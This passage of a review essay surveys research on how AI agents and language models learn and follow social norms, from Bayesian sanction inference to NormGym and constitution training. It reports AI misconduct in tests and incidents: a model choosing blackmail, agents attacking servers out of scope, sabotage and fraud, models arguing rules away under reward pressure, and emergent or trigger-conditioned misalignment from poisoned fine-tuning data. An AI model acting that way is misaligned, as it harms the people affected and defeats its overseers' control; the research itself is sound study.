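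The figure of 30 has to cover the whole episode, including the customer picking up the tomato. A customer would do that only 5 per cent of the time with a norm against it and half the time without one, so the act alone counts against the norm by 10 to 1. If the figure of 30 applied only to the telling-off, given that somebody had touched a tomato, the whole episode would favour the norm by just 3 to 1, and her confidence would end up at about 0.70. If nobody had reacted, it would have fallen below the 0.10 she started with.

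She could also be wrong about how people behave without a norm. If the stallholder keeps the tomatoes out of reach, everyone will point at them whether or not there is a norm, so she learns nothing from watching. The orchard learner made a similar mistake when it inferred a ban on moving beside a very dirty river. She is less likely to make this kind of mistake with a sanction, because people rarely tell a stranger off by accident, but she still has to work out what the sanction was for. The customer might have touched the tomatoes, ignored the queue or failed to say good morning.

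Even a sanction that is clearly about tomatoes is consistent with more than one rule, just as small sums are consistent with both plus and quus. Someone told off for touching the tomatoes at ten in the morning could have broken either "don't touch the tomatoes" or "don't touch the tomatoes before noon."

If a newcomer can learn of a rule only by breaking it, she will suffer at least one sanction that a local would avoid. The Knight essay allows for this in its formal definition of normative competence. The agent in this definition might land in any of a range of communities. It assigns probabilities to their possible norms and ways of punishing, and updates these with experience. It is competent to within a given margin if, on average across the communities, it falls short of an agent that knew the local norms from the start by no more than that margin. The essay suggests that dense sets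 of rules may make small margins possible in human communities, so silly rules might help newcomers too.

### What the designers supplied

All of these systems rely on something their designers built in. Vinitsky's agents learn what their group punishes, but the designers supplied the motive to punish with the group and the knowledge of what counts as a sanction. Real newcomers often have to learn for themselves which actions are sanctions. Vinitsky's team gives the example of drivers, who honk both to rebuke others and to warn them of danger. An agent that took every honk as a rebuke would learn the wrong norms.

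Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan supplied both a motive to comply and a list of 68 candidate rules. If the group had practised a rule outside the list, the learner could never have inferred it. The list also excludes endless variants such as the noon rule, which is partly why learning can be so fast. The list is part of the learner's inductive bias, and they chose it knowing which norms the experienced agents would practise.

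These experiments therefore can't establish whether an agent must be inclined to conform in order to follow a norm. Vinitsky's results suggest that conformity in punishment helps selfish agents agree on a norm when several would work. But a learner doesn't need that inclination to find out what a norm is. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's framework, a learner's beliefs depend on what the other agents do, so one that didn't mind breaking norms could reach the same conclusions by watching.

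Its designers would need a way to detect this. The Knight essay proposes counting how many more punishable acts an agent commits than a community member who follows the norms, including acts that no one catches.

More recent work has tried to give agents less in advance. *Normative Modules* (2024) gave agents based on language models a component that works out which institution's classifications carry authority in their group. Agents with this component found the authoritative institution more quickly and adjusted their behaviour to it. The task is close to Hadfield and Weingast's original problem, since a ruling coordinates punishment only if other members of the group follow it too. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which reviews methods for teaching norms to agents, warns that methods relying on observed data may struggle in new environments with unfamiliar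 norms.

*NormGym* (2026) tests this directly by placing a newcomer in an established community with a hidden norm, such as which places an agent may enter or the order in which agents may claim seats. It uses norms invented for the simulated communities so that a language model can't succeed just by recalling familiar ones from its training text. But what the model has already learned will still affect which rules it considers when it sees another agent punished for sitting down.

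## What language models learn from human text, examples and written rules

By the time a language model is shown another agent being punished for sitting down, it has already trained on an enormous amount of text about people sitting, queueing, apologising and complaining about one another. The writers rarely state norms outright. A novelist is unlikely to explain that nobody should sing at a job interview, but if a character sang at one, the interviewers would probably stare. A model that learns to predict how such passages continue also learns a lot about what people find odd or rude.

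Pretraining alone doesn't make a model polite. The text it learns from also depicts con men, bullies and queue-jumpers, so a model that has only been pretrained may continue a bully's speech as readily as a kind person's.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested how well language models predict such norms. They used ratings of 555 scenarios, which paired 37 behaviours, such as laughing, reading and flirting, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating for every scenario, and compared each model's typical error with how far each participant's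 ratings were from the averages.

| Model | Average error in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat using whole numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison favors the models because the participants weren't asked to predict other people's ratings. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating on a bus might rate it 9 while knowing that most people would rate it lower, and the difference counts as an error. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings mostly reflect a shared standard rather than a personal preference, but they also suggest giving people the same prediction task. Until someone does, the study is good evidence that models can estimate American opinion, but weaker evidence that they know the norms better than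 Americans do. All four models had also received further training after pretraining, so the results can't establish how much they learned from text alone.

The models tended to overestimate or underestimate the same scenarios' ratings, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.60 between their errors. People rated mumbling at the movies 4 on average, but every model rated it below 2. Mumbling sounds rude in general, though it may be the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. Three of the four models also underestimated the rating for reading in church, perhaps because people were thinking of hymn books, which the models' ratings did not reflect. A developer who checks one model's judgement against another's could therefore find that they agree even though both are wrong.

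A later test had more mixed results. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that most of the closed models it tested rated norm violations much as people did, with Claude as the exception, while all the open-source models overestimated how wrong the violations were. The models also grouped anger, contempt and disgust more tightly than people do, which could matter when a model has to interpret someone's reaction.

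### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Models can recognise a norm and still break it, just as the man who slipped in near the front of the cheese queue could have predicted the other customers' ratings perfectly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes fictional scenarios in which a model handles a company's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. In one response, the model wrote in its reasoning that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but it chose blackmail anyway because its main goal was to serve American interests.

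AI models have also behaved in similar ways outside fiction. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) mentions the OpenAI agents that attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they had written in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues) describes tests in which leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

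A model can also describe a set of values without consistently presenting them as its own. Anthropic publishes a constitution that sets out the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on text about the constitution and found that the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The difference was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

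When a model has no incentive to break a norm, knowing the norm may be nearly enough for it to comply. In *NormGym*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task and followed the norm 90.7 per cent of the time once researchers told it the norm. *NormAct* (2026) proposes a test for models that haven't been told. A model gets an ordinary goal that it could reach by either following or breaking an unstated norm. In other runs, it also gets a broad hint, such as "traffic rules", or the rule itself. A model that complies only after reading the rule was able to comply all along, but had not applied the norm to what it saw.

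### Acting by completing a pattern

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his colleagues think predicting and acting are more closely connected than these cases suggest. Their theory, first published in 2024 and revised in 2026 as *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, treats a person as something like an actor playing herself, who predicts what someone like her would do next and then does it. To make the prediction, she in effect answers three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this?

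In one example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. If there were a plate instead of the banana, she wouldn't need to remember a rule against eating plates, because that knowledge is already built into the network that makes the prediction.

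Leibo and colleagues use this difference to distinguish explicit from implicit norms. An explicit norm guides people only when they bring it to mind. For a language model, the equivalent is having the norm in its context, the text it is currently working from. An implicit norm is one that people can't state precisely, such as how close to stand during a conversation. It is stored in long-term memory, or in a model's weights (its adjustable numbers). With enough repetition, an explicit norm can become implicit. But a driver who fastens her seat belt without thinking can still state the law, so a norm stored in long-term memory isn't always hard to put into words.

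When an explicit norm conflicts with an implicit one, the theory predicts that people will usually follow the implicit norm. Someone who feels obliged to give to charity may talk herself out of it by recalling that richer people don't give. On this account, people find it much harder to talk themselves out of an implicit norm, which changes through repetition rather than reflection.

The theory also includes a test for whether someone's behaviour is sensitive to convention. Suppose we replaced a Havana resident's memories of scattered queues with memories of people standing in line. If she then became more likely to stand in line, her behaviour would count as sensitive to convention. Such sensitivity comes close to conformity, since her behaviour depends on what she remembers others doing. It doesn't require answerability, because she could change what she does without ever thinking she had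 been wrong.

The main rival is rational-choice theory, which Hadfield and Weingast used to describe their buyers. On this view, a person lists her options, predicts the result of each, and picks the one with the highest expected value. One advantage of the theory is that it easily explains why people respond to costs. If a city doubles its parking fines, fewer people will park illegally, and it seems natural to say they weighed the fine against the convenience.

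Leibo and colleagues don't deny that incentives work, but they argue that weighing the downsides of an action is itself a pattern, which people learn to apply in situations that call for it. They also object that rational-choice theorists must decide in advance what people want and assign numbers to those wants, and that small changes to these numbers can produce very different results. In their theory, people's tastes come from their culture and experience. They argue that if both theories explain the same facts, we should prefer theirs because it is simpler.

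The theory isn't obviously simpler than rational-choice theory. It needs no list of payoffs, but it starts with a network trained on a whole culture's writing, which already contains the norms the theory is supposed to explain. Its proponents accept that they have less to say about how culture began. The theory also seems too easy to fit to the facts afterwards. If a driver parks illegally despite a doubled fine, we can always say that she saw the situation as one where people like her park anyway. A rational-choice theorist who had committed to particular payoffs would have to admit a mistake.

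The theory is less speculative as an account of language models, since models do produce continuations. It also helps explain how a model can recognise blackmail and still commit it, because the most likely continuation of a story is not always the decent one. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude took the test for the beginning of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters do in such stories, many of which are science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which changed the answer to "what kind of person am I?" but not the situation.

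### Demonstrations, ratings and principles

Developers can change how a model completes a pattern by showing it examples of good behaviour, rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly, or training it on written principles, with or without reasons for them. Most combine these methods. When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was moving from a simple list of principles towards teaching its chatbot how to think.

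Anthropic's own experiments give some support to this change. Kutasov and colleagues began with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of tests involving blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well. Although the examples closely resembled the tests, the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Selecting examples by a model's ratings was less effective than either method, apparently because the ratings were a poor measure of good behaviour in these situations.

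The most efficient training examples were quite unlike the tests. A person faced an ethical dilemma and asked the AI for advice, so the AI itself wasn't tempted to misbehave. About 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1 per cent, matching the effect of 85 million tokens of scenarios like the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of conduct.

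Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their experiments didn't fully separate reasons from other differences between the examples. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. The unrevised answers also gave advice about ethical dilemmas, so discussing such problems alone was not enough. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice, or both.

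Rewards can also improve behaviour that they didn't target. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers devoted 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning to exercises that rewarded beneficial traits. Its score on a test of such traits rose to 0.607, compared with 0.406 for a model given the same amount of ordinary training. The first model improved on all seven traits that the researchers had kept out of the exercises, and it deceived less when using software tools, which the exercises hadn't covered.

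Another method is to train a model on documents about how it should behave. Anthropic reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by training it on text about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement from training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

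OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less encouraging result. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well and another on the same number about AIs that chose badly. The two models gave different answers to questions that closely resembled the documents. But after training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, they behaved similarly in most conversations, and in tests of models acting as agents they did no better or worse on average than a model trained on neither set.

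OpenAI's documents mostly described an AI choosing between two actions, while Anthropic's explained a character at length and narrated the thinking behind its decisions. OpenAI also left out ordinary safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites several other studies in which this kind of early training made models behave better, so OpenAI's result may reflect its particular documents more than the method.

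### Whether reasons protect a rule

Khursheed and colleagues compared rules with and without reasons more directly by training a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, on three constitutions. All three contained the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. The last two were easy to measure because the model had neither preference before training. The first constitution only listed the rules, the second added that the model must follow them because its constitution assigned them, and the third justified the other four rules as serving American interests. The models learned the rules well, and when asked about their choices, they gave the justifications they had been taught.

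The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b answered 8 per cent of such requests harmfully before this training and 82 per cent after 60 rounds of it. The models with constitutions had reached 60 per cent by then, but after 120 rounds they were about as harmful as the original. It made little difference which constitution they had learned.

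The constitutions did affect how the models reasoned. Of their harmful answers, 92 per cent came after an argument that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model. One model justified explaining how to make a shiv by calling it "just a small weapon". Like Wittgenstein's pupil, the model kept the words of its rule and changed what they required. But the pupil did what came naturally to him, whereas the researchers had rewarded the model for answering.

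This fits Leibo's prediction about conflicts between implicit and explicit norms. The rewards had changed the model's weights, and its reasoning then got around the rule. Putting the constitution back into the model's instructions still left harmful answers far above their earlier level.

The experiment is a poor test of good reasons, though. The constitution with justifications told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That reason has nothing to do with the people who might get hurt, and a model could easily conclude that a single shiv wouldn't affect America's lead. Khursheed and colleagues also used only one small model and trained it once on each constitution. Their results don't contradict Anthropic's, since Kutasov and colleagues never claimed their methods would withstand training that rewards bad behaviour.

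Training can also make a model better at using written principles that are new to it. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that teaches models to reason about whatever principles they are given, rather than a fixed set. When tested on principles left out of training, five models trained this way won 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of head-to-head comparisons against models that only had the principles in their instructions.

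### When narrow training spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it acts against what its developers intended, usually in a harmful way. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

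Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The assistant's answers were identical in the two insecure sets, so the code alone can't have caused the wider change. Betley's team suggested that an assistant who secretly gives a customer flawed code probably has bad intentions, while one who helps a teacher needn't have them.

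The insecure-code examples fit many rules, including "write flawed code" and "harm people who trust you". We would also take them as evidence about the assistant's character. If a customer found out that a plumber had secretly damaged her pipes, she wouldn't trust his advice about medicine either. The three-year-olds who watched a stranger play with rubbish also took the stranger's intentions into account.

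*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation and weakens as prompts become less like the training examples. The researchers compared a model's internal representations of different prompts before fine-tuning. The further a prompt's representation was from those of the training examples, the less likely the prompt was to produce bad behaviour after fine-tuning.

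### Asking for the behaviour during training

If a request can change what a model learns from bad examples, developers can add one on purpose. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on code that passes a few known tests but fails on other inputs, and changed the training prompts to ask for such code. When prompts after training didn't ask for it, the models produced less of it than they otherwise would have. The method worked in four settings and only slightly reduced the abilities that the researchers wanted the models to gain.

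Prompts that drew out the bad behaviour more strongly before training also gave better protection. This is probably because training changes a model only as much as is needed to make the examples more probable. If the prompt already makes bad code probable, training changes the model less, so the model is less likely to start writing bad code unasked. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found something like the reverse when they inserted an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve one's goals before examples of good behaviour. The instruction made the examples more effective.

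In a companion paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried the method on the insecure-code examples. When they told the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant", it later misbehaved less in ordinary conversations.

However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the bad behaviour could return when a prompt resembled the training examples. They tested GPT-4.1 models trained on the insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes. The models behaved well when asked ordinary questions, as Betley's team had reported, but 7.1 per cent of their answers were misaligned when the same questions were put inside a message about preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3 per cent.

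In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on examples that led them to answer as Adolf Hitler, and included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Most of the resulting models hardly ever claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but shares most of its words. The models seem to have learned to react to the instruction's wording as well as its meaning. The problem depends on the details of the training. A different instruction had far fewer side effects, and in an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 stopped reacting to the opposite instruction when it was trained on answers it had written itself.

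### What examples alone leave open

Mixing good examples with bad ones can teach a model to behave differently in ordinary conversation without replacing what it learned from the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. But when the researchers asked it to write its answers in a format used for computer code, 25 per cent were misaligned.

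The researchers also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were safe. A person who read them all might conclude that the author was trying to poison people who eat fish, or that the author was dangerous in general. The model's behaviour fell between these two interpretations. It gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

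Few people would have thought of this rule before seeing the results, even though it fits the recipes. Developers can add examples or reasons to exclude a wrong rule only if they have thought of it. A developer who tested the recipe model only on road trips would have found nothing wrong.

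## Whether language models pick up an unfamiliar group's norms

A language model finishes most of its training before it starts working with a particular group of people or agents. Some of their norms may not appear in its training text, so it has to learn them from what happens while it works with them. Two studies from 2026 test whether models can do this. Other experiments address the simpler questions of whether a model gives way to a majority and whether a group of models can settle on a shared way of doing something.

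### Yielding to a majority and agreeing on a name

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted Asch's experiment for 12 open-weight models. Each model answered questions with a single correct answer, including a written version of Asch's line task, after seeing seven other participants give the same wrong answer. On average, the models abandoned their own answer for the majority's in 13.3 per cent of trials, or 6.7 per cent if they had to reason step by step first. People did so in 32 per cent of trials in a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues used as their template.

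Group membership also affected how often the models conformed. Some models were told that they belonged to Group Blue, a label with no further meaning. They conformed in 16.4 per cent of trials when the majority was also blue, but in only 4.2 per cent when it was green. People in the 1990 experiment showed the same tendency much more strongly. A single ally who gives the right answer makes people far less likely to conform, but did not have this effect on the models. An ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally did not, the models conformed more often than they had without an ally. Most of these group effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step.

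The majority in these trials was always wrong, so a model that went along with it made a mistake. Someone new to a queue should give the majority much more weight, because what most people do is evidence of the norm. If models discount what outsiders do, they might also be slow to learn the norms of a group they don't belong to, but Soffer and colleagues didn't test this.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of the same model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five turns, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group. Even so, all 24 agents came to use the same letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four models tested.

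The agents didn't need information about the majority's choices. In a version with only two letters, agents that had matched on their first turn kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and those that hadn't matched switched 97.3 per cent of the time. A letter that produced many matches early on therefore tended to spread. Some letters became the norm more often than others, even when agents had shown no preference for them on the first turn. The preference appeared by an agent's third turn, once its history included both successes and failures.

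An agent that picks a different letter from the shared one loses points, but nobody treats the choice as wrong, so the shared letter isn't yet a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers who study norms among language models also need to measure what the agents expect of one another.

The models may also have encountered the naming game in training, since it is a classic in research on conventions. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the results can't be distinguished from data leakage, where a model has already seen the test material in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that a model relying on memory would ignore its partners and choose a predetermined symbol, whereas these agents had to adapt to the letters they encountered.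 This is a good answer to the suggestion that the models had memorised the outcome, but they could still have learned in training that players in such games stick with whatever worked last time.

Later results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the model. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), researchers gave each agent the list of names in its own order. The groups took longer to agree but still settled on the same name, so a preference the agents already shared may partly explain the agreement. The researchers also planted agents that never gave up a rival name, to test how many it would take to overturn an established convention. It took 20 per cent of the group with two models and 30 per cent or more with five others. The convention survived every attempt with two further models, and no convention formed with another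 two.

### Why the tests use invented norms

Recall is an even bigger problem for tests of everyday norms, so both 2026 studies use silly rules made up for the experiment. A model could not have learned from its training text that the members of one group write "drendal" instead of "and", so if it starts to do the same, it must have learned this from the group.

Because the norms are invented, the tests may underestimate how well a model would learn a real norm that resembles ones it knows. Invented norms take away much of the help that prior knowledge gives. For example, a visitor to Havana who has never seen people queue without standing in a line still knows that people are usually served in some order, which rules out many possibilities.

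### A debate with a hidden condition for joining

In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, tries to answer hard multiple-choice exam questions with help from two other agents. They share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message obeyed a norm that nobody has told it about. Otherwise, each of them replies "No response." The newcomer gets more questions right when the others share their reasoning.

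Each run uses one of 48 norms. Some require a symbol, such as a star or a tick. Others require that a message have fewer than 30 words, have exactly three paragraphs, or use the invented word "frim" at least three times. A run consists of 50 questions with three rounds of discussion each. At first the newcomer mostly watches the other two agents talk to each other, and by the end it takes part in every round.

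The researchers first gave the newcomer only a record of its last ten debates as memory. It hardly ever followed the norm, even when they used a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent, far lower than when the other agents shared their reasoning unconditionally.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that a newcomer needs a component designed for learning norms. But the memory-only newcomer's instructions never mention a norm. They encourage it to debate, and to find constructive ways of restarting the conversation if others won't engage. A model given these instructions might take "No response." for a technical fault, or try to be more persuasive. Its failure shows that it didn't suspect a norm, and suspecting one is part of normative competence. But the failure doesn't show whether it could have worked out the norm if it had known there was one. Adding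 a sentence to the instructions saying that a norm exists would test this.

The four components that Wynn's team added, which they call normative modules, each use a second model to rewrite the newcomer's draft before it is sent:

- Direct Edit shows the second model some past conversations and asks it to make the draft consistent with them. It never states a rule.
- Infer + Edit asks for a one- or two-sentence summary of what the agents expect, and then edits the draft to fit the summary.
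- Contrastive compares the established agents' messages with those of the newcomer that met with a refusal, and looks for the difference.
- Theory of Mind asks what each of the other agents believes the norm to be and how strongly it enforces it, and combines the answers into a single rule.

All four modules helped, but by very different amounts. Direct Edit did best: about 61 per cent of the newcomer's messages followed the norm. The choice of second model mattered at least as much as the choice of module. Averaged over the modules, Gemma 4 31B reached 69 per cent, Qwen3 8B 36 per cent and GPT-5 Nano 35 per cent. Infer + Edit reached 63 per cent with Gemma but only 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Qwen, perhaps because a bad summary spoils every edit based on it.

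More elaborate reasoning about other minds added little. In a test on six norms with Qwen, Theory of Mind scored 20.0 per cent. Also asking what the other agents thought of the newcomer raised the score to 21.1 per cent, but required two more model calls for each update.

Norms that needed one small insertion were the easiest, at about 61 per cent. Norms that required a word an exact number of times averaged 17 per cent, which may reflect the models' ability to count more than their grasp of the norm. But some gaps are hard to explain by difficulty. With Direct Edit, Qwen began its messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time when that was the required word. A model that had understood that messages must start with a certain word should have managed both.

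The modules' own instructions also affect some scores. In Contrastive, the editing model is instructed to use plain text without special characters, although many of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. In Theory of Mind, the model is instructed to ignore differences in length, which makes a norm about short messages hard to detect.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Wynn's team then gave the established agents personal habits as well as the norm. One agent might put a star in its messages, though a message needed only a lightning bolt to get an answer. The newcomer often copied both. In general, the combinations of module and model that followed the norm most also copied the most habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which direct the second model's attention to refusals, copied habits somewhat less than the others.

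The rules that the modules wrote down are more informative than the rates. In the lightning-bolt case, Theory of Mind's rule correctly required every message to contain the lightning bolt, but it also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", which were only habits. In another case, where the norm was to include a star, Contrastive's rule required "velmish" and left out the star.

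The rates are harder to interpret. The newcomer counts as copying if it reproduces any of several habits, but it has only one norm to follow. Some habits, such as using the word "side", could appear in a message by chance. In Direct Edit, the second model is also told to match the patterns in past conversations, so it is following instructions when it copies a star.

Copying is also a sensible policy as long as it carries no penalty. A newcomer that includes the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish" in every message will always get an answer. To find out which of them matters, it would have to leave some out and risk a refusal, but two of the 150 rounds in a run would be enough. It could send a message with only two of the four, see whether it got an answer, and then test one of the remaining candidates by itself. The modules' instructions don't include experiments like this, and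 Wynn's team leave the question of when to watch and when to take part to future work.

The researchers tested whether the newcomer would copy more selectively if copying used up words it needed. They limited its messages to 200 words and replaced the established agents' short habits with long ones, such as opening with a fourteen-line Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps before the answer. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. A newcomer that copied the sonnet would have little room left for the question or the norm.

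Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply with nearly every module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the second models, both fell by more than half. Wynn's team infer that the models kept copying when they should have stopped, and contrast this with the preschoolers, who copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a downside for them. This is plausible, particularly because the drop was largest where copying had been most common, but these falls are only indirect evidence of copying. A lightning bolt is also harder to spot in a conversation full of sonnets and numbered steps, so some newcomers may not have found the norm at all.

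### Learning where one may walk and sit

The newcomer in *NormGym* moves around a simple map of a café or another public place with five to nine other agents. It has to reach a target, such as the counter or a chair, and then leave. All the agents are subject to one norm from a set of 50. An access norm might forbid the left-hand door, while a procedure norm might allow agents to move only on even-numbered turns. Coordination norms set the shape of the queue, which may have to zigzag or bend to the left. Allocation norms divide things among the agents, for example by assigning a separate door to each of three groups marked by shirt colour.

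An agent can break any of these norms, but a red cross visible to everyone then appears on it for one turn. At least one of the established agents doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer sees other agents penalised. After each of 200 turns, the newcomer writes its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. The researchers then fix its final guess and test it in new episodes where the shortest route always breaks the norm, so it can't comply by luck. To succeed, it must finish the task without breaking the norm.

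| Norms | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human for each norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Procedure | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Coordination | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% | 88% |
| Allocation | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% | 67% |
| All | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 90.7% | 88% |

Opus 5 had little trouble getting around the café, scoring 95.7 per cent on the task if violations are ignored. Not knowing the norm held GPT-5.6 Sol back, especially for queues, where its score rose from 20.8 to 91.7 per cent when it was told the norm. The four smaller models succeeded in at most 3.3 per cent of episodes. The stronger models could apply what they learned in other places, since Opus 5 still succeeded in 51.3 per cent of episodes when the same norm applied somewhere it had never seen.

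These percentages come from 150 episodes per model but only 50 periods of learning, because each guess was tested three times. The ranking of models within a single group of norms therefore rests on 11 to 16 guesses and could easily change.

The human figure of 88 per cent reflects the best attempt at each norm, not average performance. Fifty people each tried two norms out of a set of 25, so each norm had about four attempts, and the researchers kept the best one to check that the tasks could be solved. If every attempt had a 41 per cent chance of complete success and otherwise failed, the chance that at least one of four people succeeded would be 1 − 0.59⁴, or about 88 per cent. The average person could therefore have done worse than Opus 5, and the human figure would still be 88 per cent. People may in fact do much better than that, but the best attempts alone don't show how well they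 do on average.

*NormGym* also trained ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, which used no language, for a million steps on each norm. The better of two designs succeeded in 12.7 per cent of episodes in the café where it had trained and 2.0 per cent elsewhere. The penalty for one violation was as large as the total reward for both parts of the task. The agents stood still for more than half their turns, and for the whole episode in about a fifth of the café tests. They seem to have learned caution from the penalty more than they learned the norm.

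### One's own penalties and other people's

The newcomer's guess at the norm tended to improve after a red cross appeared on the newcomer itself. It improved less when the cross was on another agent, and hardly at all after the newcomer watched other agents comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents may not move when an agent from another group is within six squares. It then saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but it kept this guess for 56 turns and changed it only when it was penalized itself. Most of the learning happened in the first 50 turns. The guesses changed little after that, although the penalties continued.

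We should expect a difference between penalties and compliance. But the woman at the tomato stall learned a lot from a telling-off aimed at a stranger. A penalty is equally good evidence of a norm whoever receives it, so a newcomer that learns mainly from its own penalties wastes information and has to cause offence to learn. Most of the human participants reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own penalties.

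How the newcomer received information may explain part of the gap. Its written record lists its own penalties from recent turns and up to five older ones. Other agents' penalties appear only as red crosses in the picture for that turn. A model that failed to notice a cross, or didn't mention it in its own notes, could not use it later. This can't explain the whole gap, because the newcomer could identify the 173 harmless moves from the written positions. A fairer comparison would record everyone's penalties the same way.

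Li and colleagues, who built *NormGym*, also tried to train the missing ability into a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Depending on the version, it learned to pick the right norm from a list, choose a permitted move, or judge whether another agent's move broke the norm. It got clearly better at these exercises. For example, its accuracy in judging other agents' moves under unseen norms rose from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

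Little of this carried over to the full test. Neither the untrained model nor the version trained only on that judging exercise ever succeeded. The test had 51 episodes, three for each of 17 norms, and the best version, which practised both moving and judging, succeeded in seven of them (13.7 per cent). Even this version barely changed its guesses after watching others. A larger model might gain more, but this one's ability to judge a move when asked was clearly not enough to make it look for the norm during its task.

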